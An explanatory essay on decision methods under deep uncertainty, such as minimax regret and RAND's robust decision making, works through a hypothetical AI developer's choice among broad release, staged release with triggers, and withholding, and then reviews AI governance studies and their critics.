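The developer switches from staged release to withholding because of an option it doesn't take. This switch violates Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option worth choosing from a long list is still worth choosing from a shorter list that includes it. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, an exercise sheet for a university course, has students construct a similar case.

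The new option doesn't change the losses from staged release or withholding, so it is hard to see why it should change the choice between them, even if it shows how much better the developer could do when the safeguards fail. A sensible precaution is to repeat the ranking with each losing option removed in turn. If the winner changes, the developer needs a better reason for the choice than the regret table.

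### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND as a method for what they call deep uncertainty, where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely different values of its variables are, or how to judge the outcomes.

Disagreement about outcomes can matter as much as disagreement about probabilities. In the release example, suppose missed benefits account for 10 of the loss from staged release and all of the loss from withholding. Someone who gives these benefits a third of the weight gets expected losses of 11 for broad release, 6.8 for staged release and 10 for withholding. Broad release drops from first place to last, even though the probabilities are the same.

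A robust strategy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across many plausible futures, and for people with different values. To find one, analysts propose a strategy, test it in many simulated cases, look for the ones where it fails, revise it and repeat. Scenario discovery is one way to describe the failures.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on sustainable development, using a simple model of the economy, population and environment in a rich North and a poor South. They asked what governments should do now to reduce pollution per unit of economic output.

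Their first plan, "Slight Speed-Up", increased the yearly rate of reduction by one percentage point. It did well in three futures based on scenarios from a group of environmental researchers, but a small change to one of those futures could make it fail badly. None of the 16 fixed plans they tried was robust. Modest plans did too little if pollution was dangerous, and ambitious ones were too expensive if the problem mostly solved itself.

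The next plan, "No Increase", set an emissions target that governments had to meet at any cost. The computer searched for the plan's worst case and found a future in which reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. In that future, the plan ruined the South's economy. A third plan, "Safety Valve", kept the target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of GDP.

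Safety Valve still had high regret in 51 of 2,278 cases. The researchers brought in probabilities only at this point. They calculated how likely the 51 cases would have to be for another plan to be better, rather than estimating how likely they were. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other cases, giving the 51 a total probability of about 19%. Decision makers could then focus on whether the true probability was that high.

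The same calculation works for the release example. If partial failures are three times as likely as complete ones, and the choice doesn't affect the odds, broad release has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of a problem is below 27%. Above that, staged release is best. Two experts who put the chance at 5% and 20% can therefore both support broad release. Withholding is best only if the chance of complete failure is above one third, whatever the other weights are.

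Lempert and colleagues present their study as a demonstration, not policy advice. RAND experts stood in for the people whom the decisions would affect, and the model left out policies such as education. The search also found a future in which pollution caused waves of epidemics under Safety Valve and even the best available plan had a dismal result. Sometimes no option is robust, and the most useful response is then to look for new ones.

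### Margins and triggers

In the release example, staged release meets the ceiling of 50 exactly, so it would fail if the true loss were even slightly higher than the estimate. A developer who wants to allow for losses 20% above the estimates has to lower the ceiling to 50/1.2, or about 42, which only withholding meets. If the weights above are right, adding this margin raises the expected loss from 13.5 to 30.

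Revising the plan may be cheaper. Suppose the developer starts with a small group of customers, expands quickly if the safeguards hold and withdraws the model if they fail. This might lower the losses from staged release to 5, 20 and 35:

| | Worst loss | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad release | 100 | 70 | 11 |
| Staged release | 50 | 20 | 13.5 |
| Withholding | 30 | 30 | 30 |
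| Staged release with triggers | 35 | 5 | 8.75 |

The new plan meets the ceiling, including its margin, and is best by both regret and expected loss. Only minimax loss still favours withholding. The plan works only if the developer can take the model back, so the developer cannot publish the weights under it.

The developer also has to decide in advance which observations will trigger a withdrawal, and earlier triggers are less reliable. Suppose 100,000 queries would produce 5 harmful answers on average if the safeguards hold and 20 if they fail. Withdrawing the model at 12 harmful answers would cause a false alarm about 0.5% of the time and miss a failure about 2% of the time. After 10,000 queries, the averages are 0.5 and 2. Withdrawing at two harmful answers would then cause a false alarm 9% of the time and miss a failure 41% of the time.

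Some triggers may also come too late to be useful. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of areas where everyone has an incentive to keep information secret. The first visible sign there may appear just when it is time to act, so planners have to prepare for many events that will never happen.

Regulators also need the means to act on a trigger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that they have the resources to act early and on a large scale, and that they respond quickly when conditions change. It also calls for risk thresholds suited to complex systems. For a release table, one useful trigger would be any serious incident that fits none of the rows, because it shows that the table needs revision.

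### Have people used this for AI policy?

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), also from RAND, applies robust decision making to automation. It distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already do. Sytsma simulated 81 combinations of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures that differed in, for example, how fast automation spreads and how much it raises productivity.

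All the best combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the aim was growth or less inequality. Whether to encourage horizontal automation too depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Governments can therefore adopt the first measure while they investigate the two factors that determine the second. However, the study covers income and inequality, not misuse or loss of control.

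Other projects share the aim but use less computation. In July 2026, Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, they mapped two very different futures and looked for actions in 2026 that would be worth taking in either. That is a practical way to start a discussion, but two futures are a weak test of an action. Even Slight Speed-Up, which did well in three futures, failed in a close variant of one of them.

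*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), however AGI develops, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible. This resembles a worst-case rule combined with an adaptive plan. As with any worst-case rule, one weakness is that planners must first decide which disasters to consider.

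The LessWrong proposal calls for software that AI policy organisations could use to test their plans in tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author had not seen this kind of computational modelling in AI governance, although Sytsma's study comes close. The author also warns that if several organisations adapt the same basic model, they may all make the same mistakes, whereas at present one organisation may happen to be prepared for an event that the others missed.

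### Do people who refuse probabilities use them anyway?

Critics suspect that these methods still rely on unstated probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people implicitly use the probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. For example, Safety Valve has low regret in 98% of cases, but nobody would call the plan robust if its 51 failures were the most likely futures. Analysts also judge probability when they leave out a future because it is implausible.

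Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge asks why anyone should settle for "good enough", since a decision maker could care about robustness and still look for the best option. They draw possible answers from decision theory and voting theory.

Supporters reply that made-up probabilities do more damage. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that prediction-based methods can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. In the release example, a small change in the weights switches the choice from broad to staged release. Changing them from 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 raises the expected loss from 11 to 18 for broad release and from 13.5 to 16 for staged release. Few experts could say confidently which set of weights is better, yet a report that gave only the first set would make broad release look clearly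 right.

The critics seem to be right that nobody can avoid judging probabilities altogether, but a decision maker can make fewer of these judgements and make them later. To choose between broad and staged release, the developer only needs to know whether the chance of a problem is above about 27%, or above a lower threshold if broad release attracts attackers. That is easier to judge than the exact probability, and people who disagree about it at least know what evidence would matter.

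*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses whether robust decision making is a new standard of what makes a decision right or a practical procedure for institutions. If it is a standard, reversals caused by an unused option are a serious defect. They matter less if analysts use regret mainly to find a plan's weak points and improve it, as Lempert and colleagues did.

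People can also use probabilities for some uncertainties and not others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes a climate study that did this with 100 model structures from published research. Within each structure, the researchers averaged over the uncertain parameters. They gave the structures no probabilities and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all 100. The choice still depends on which structures other researchers had published.

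An AI developer could divide the uncertainties similarly, using measured failure rates for known attacks, with their margins of error, and a separate row for each way attackers might respond to the release. If staged release were best in every row, the developer would not need to know how likely each response was.
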